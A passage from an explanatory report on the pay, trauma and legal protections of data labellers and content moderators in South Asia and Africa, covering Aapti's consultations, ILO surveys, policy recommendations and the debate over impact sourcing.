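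Consultations cannot show how common such harms are. The researchers found participants through their reading, recommendations and their own networks, and many were organisers or researchers who are especially likely to meet workers with grievances. Only 21 of the experts agreed to be named, including seven from African organisations and two from South Asian ones. At the consultations, trauma was a dominant theme for Africa and Southeast Asia, while the South Asian discussion was more about legal status and social security. This may reflect a real difference in conditions, or only that fewer people in South Asia study and campaign about moderation. The researchers note that data work gets little attention there.

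That is a large gap, since India provides about 36% of the image and video labelling that some of the world's biggest technology firms buy, according to ThePrint. Nighat, a policy analyst at Aapti and a co-author of the UNDP chapter, told BehanBox that even the industry's size is hard to establish. India's labour force survey has a category for data entry clerks but leaves out newer kinds of data work, so researchers have no reliable list or count to draw a representative sample from.

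In *The human cogs in the AI machine*, ILO researchers Rani and Williams used surveys of data workers in India and Kenya and found low pay, long hours, intense pressure and inadequate social protection, even among workers with advanced degrees. The surveys support Aapti's account of pay and working conditions and make it less likely that the pattern merely reflects whom Aapti consulted. But the conference abstract gives no sample sizes or percentages, and it mentions reduced well-being but not how many people suffer from trauma. Rani and Williams add that pressure for fast, cheap data can introduce bias into AI systems. If so, AI companies have a practical reason to treat workers better, much as Gray argued at the 2020 roundtable.

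For countries where the workers live, Aapti's researchers recommend written contracts, a living wage and 30 days' notice before a long assignment ends. They say employers should grade tasks by how disturbing they are, limit exposure and pay extra for the worst material. Independent trauma specialists should provide care, and governments should ban agreements that stop workers from reporting abuses and protect the right to organise. The exposure limits are essential because hazard pay alone could draw the poorest workers towards the most harmful tasks.

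The researchers also want the AI companies' home countries to require them to disclose how many data workers they use and what risks those workers face, and to hold them responsible for conditions at their contractors. This may be the most important recommendation, since a contractor on a tight budget can do little if its client can take the work elsewhere. They also suggest that countries in the Global South agree on minimum standards, so that companies have less reason to move work between them. By contrast, a bill proposed in Kenya in 2024 would have protected companies such as Meta and Google from liability for abuses by their outsourcing contractors, according to the GIZ report.

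Development agencies should fund long-term health studies and monitoring by workers' own organisations. One such organisation, Kenya's Data Labelers Association, is drafting model contracts. Its founding president, Joan Kinyua, was among the experts Aapti consulted.

### The argument over impact sourcing

Impact sourcing means sending work to poorer regions or disadvantaged groups to raise their incomes. Its supporters can point to people who had few other options. In 2020 iMerit had more than 2,500 full-time workers, of whom 52% were women and over 80% came from under-resourced backgrounds. Its representative at the roundtable, Jai Natarajan (not to be confused with Sarayu), said that such recruits showed "phenomenal retention, phenomenal motivation" and that, with suitable training, people with little formal education could do complex work. The industry as a whole hires from similar groups.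 FiftyTwo's *Human Touch* cites a finding by NASSCOM, India's IT industry body, that over 80% of employees in data annotation come from rural, semi-rural or underserved backgrounds.

In early 2023 the news site Context interviewed Anu K, who lived in a small town in Kerala. She had a master's degree but few options for work nearby until the labelling firm Infolks hired her. She earned about $220 a month, worked from nine to five and found the job interesting. Muzammil Hussain, founder of the labelling firm Tika Data, said monthly pay of $183 to $305 was very good for a village, where women had few other opportunities.

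Sarayu Natarajan made a similar point about digital labelling in general when she told Context that it can bring more women into employment because people can do it remotely, and that others see it as "respectable work that women can do without leaving their home". She added that women have less access to phones and laptops and find it harder to borrow money to buy them. A firm that provides an office and computers removes that obstacle, though its employees then have to leave home. She also said that people see the work as "clean and safe", which may be true of drawing boxes around cars but is not true of labelling violent or abusive material.

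Urvashi Aneja, director of the research group Digital Futures Lab, was more sceptical, telling Context that annotators are "at the bottom of the AI value chain" and that much of their work is precarious. The pay Hussain described is also low by international standards. Assuming a full-time month of about 180 hours, it comes to between $1.00 and $1.70 an hour, no more than the Kenyan pay that caused an outcry. Whether it is fair depends on the comparison, since it may be much better than anything else in the village and still a small fraction of what the client would pay in the United States.

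Good local pay does not guarantee good conditions. A worker in Nigeria told Context that he earned about $1.50 an hour, roughly four times the minimum wage, but that his employer tracked his day "to the second" and that he sometimes worked unpaid overtime. The company said its staff worked no more than eight hours a day unless they volunteered for paid overtime. Sama, one of the best-known impact sourcing companies, hired 43 moderators in Kenya who later sued Meta, alleging they had lost their jobs and been blacklisted for trying to form a union.

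High retention is weak evidence that workers are content, because people who have no other work available also stay. A well-meaning contractor cannot protect its staff from a client that pays too little. Labelling companies told the Partnership on AI that they wanted buyers to have realistic expectations about price and terms, according to its *Responsible Sourcing Across the Data Supply Line*. Hussain set up his firm in villages because clients pay little for simple work and costs there are lower. The firm can bring income to women who need it, but it could afford proper notice, exposure limits and a living wage only if its clients agreed to pay more.
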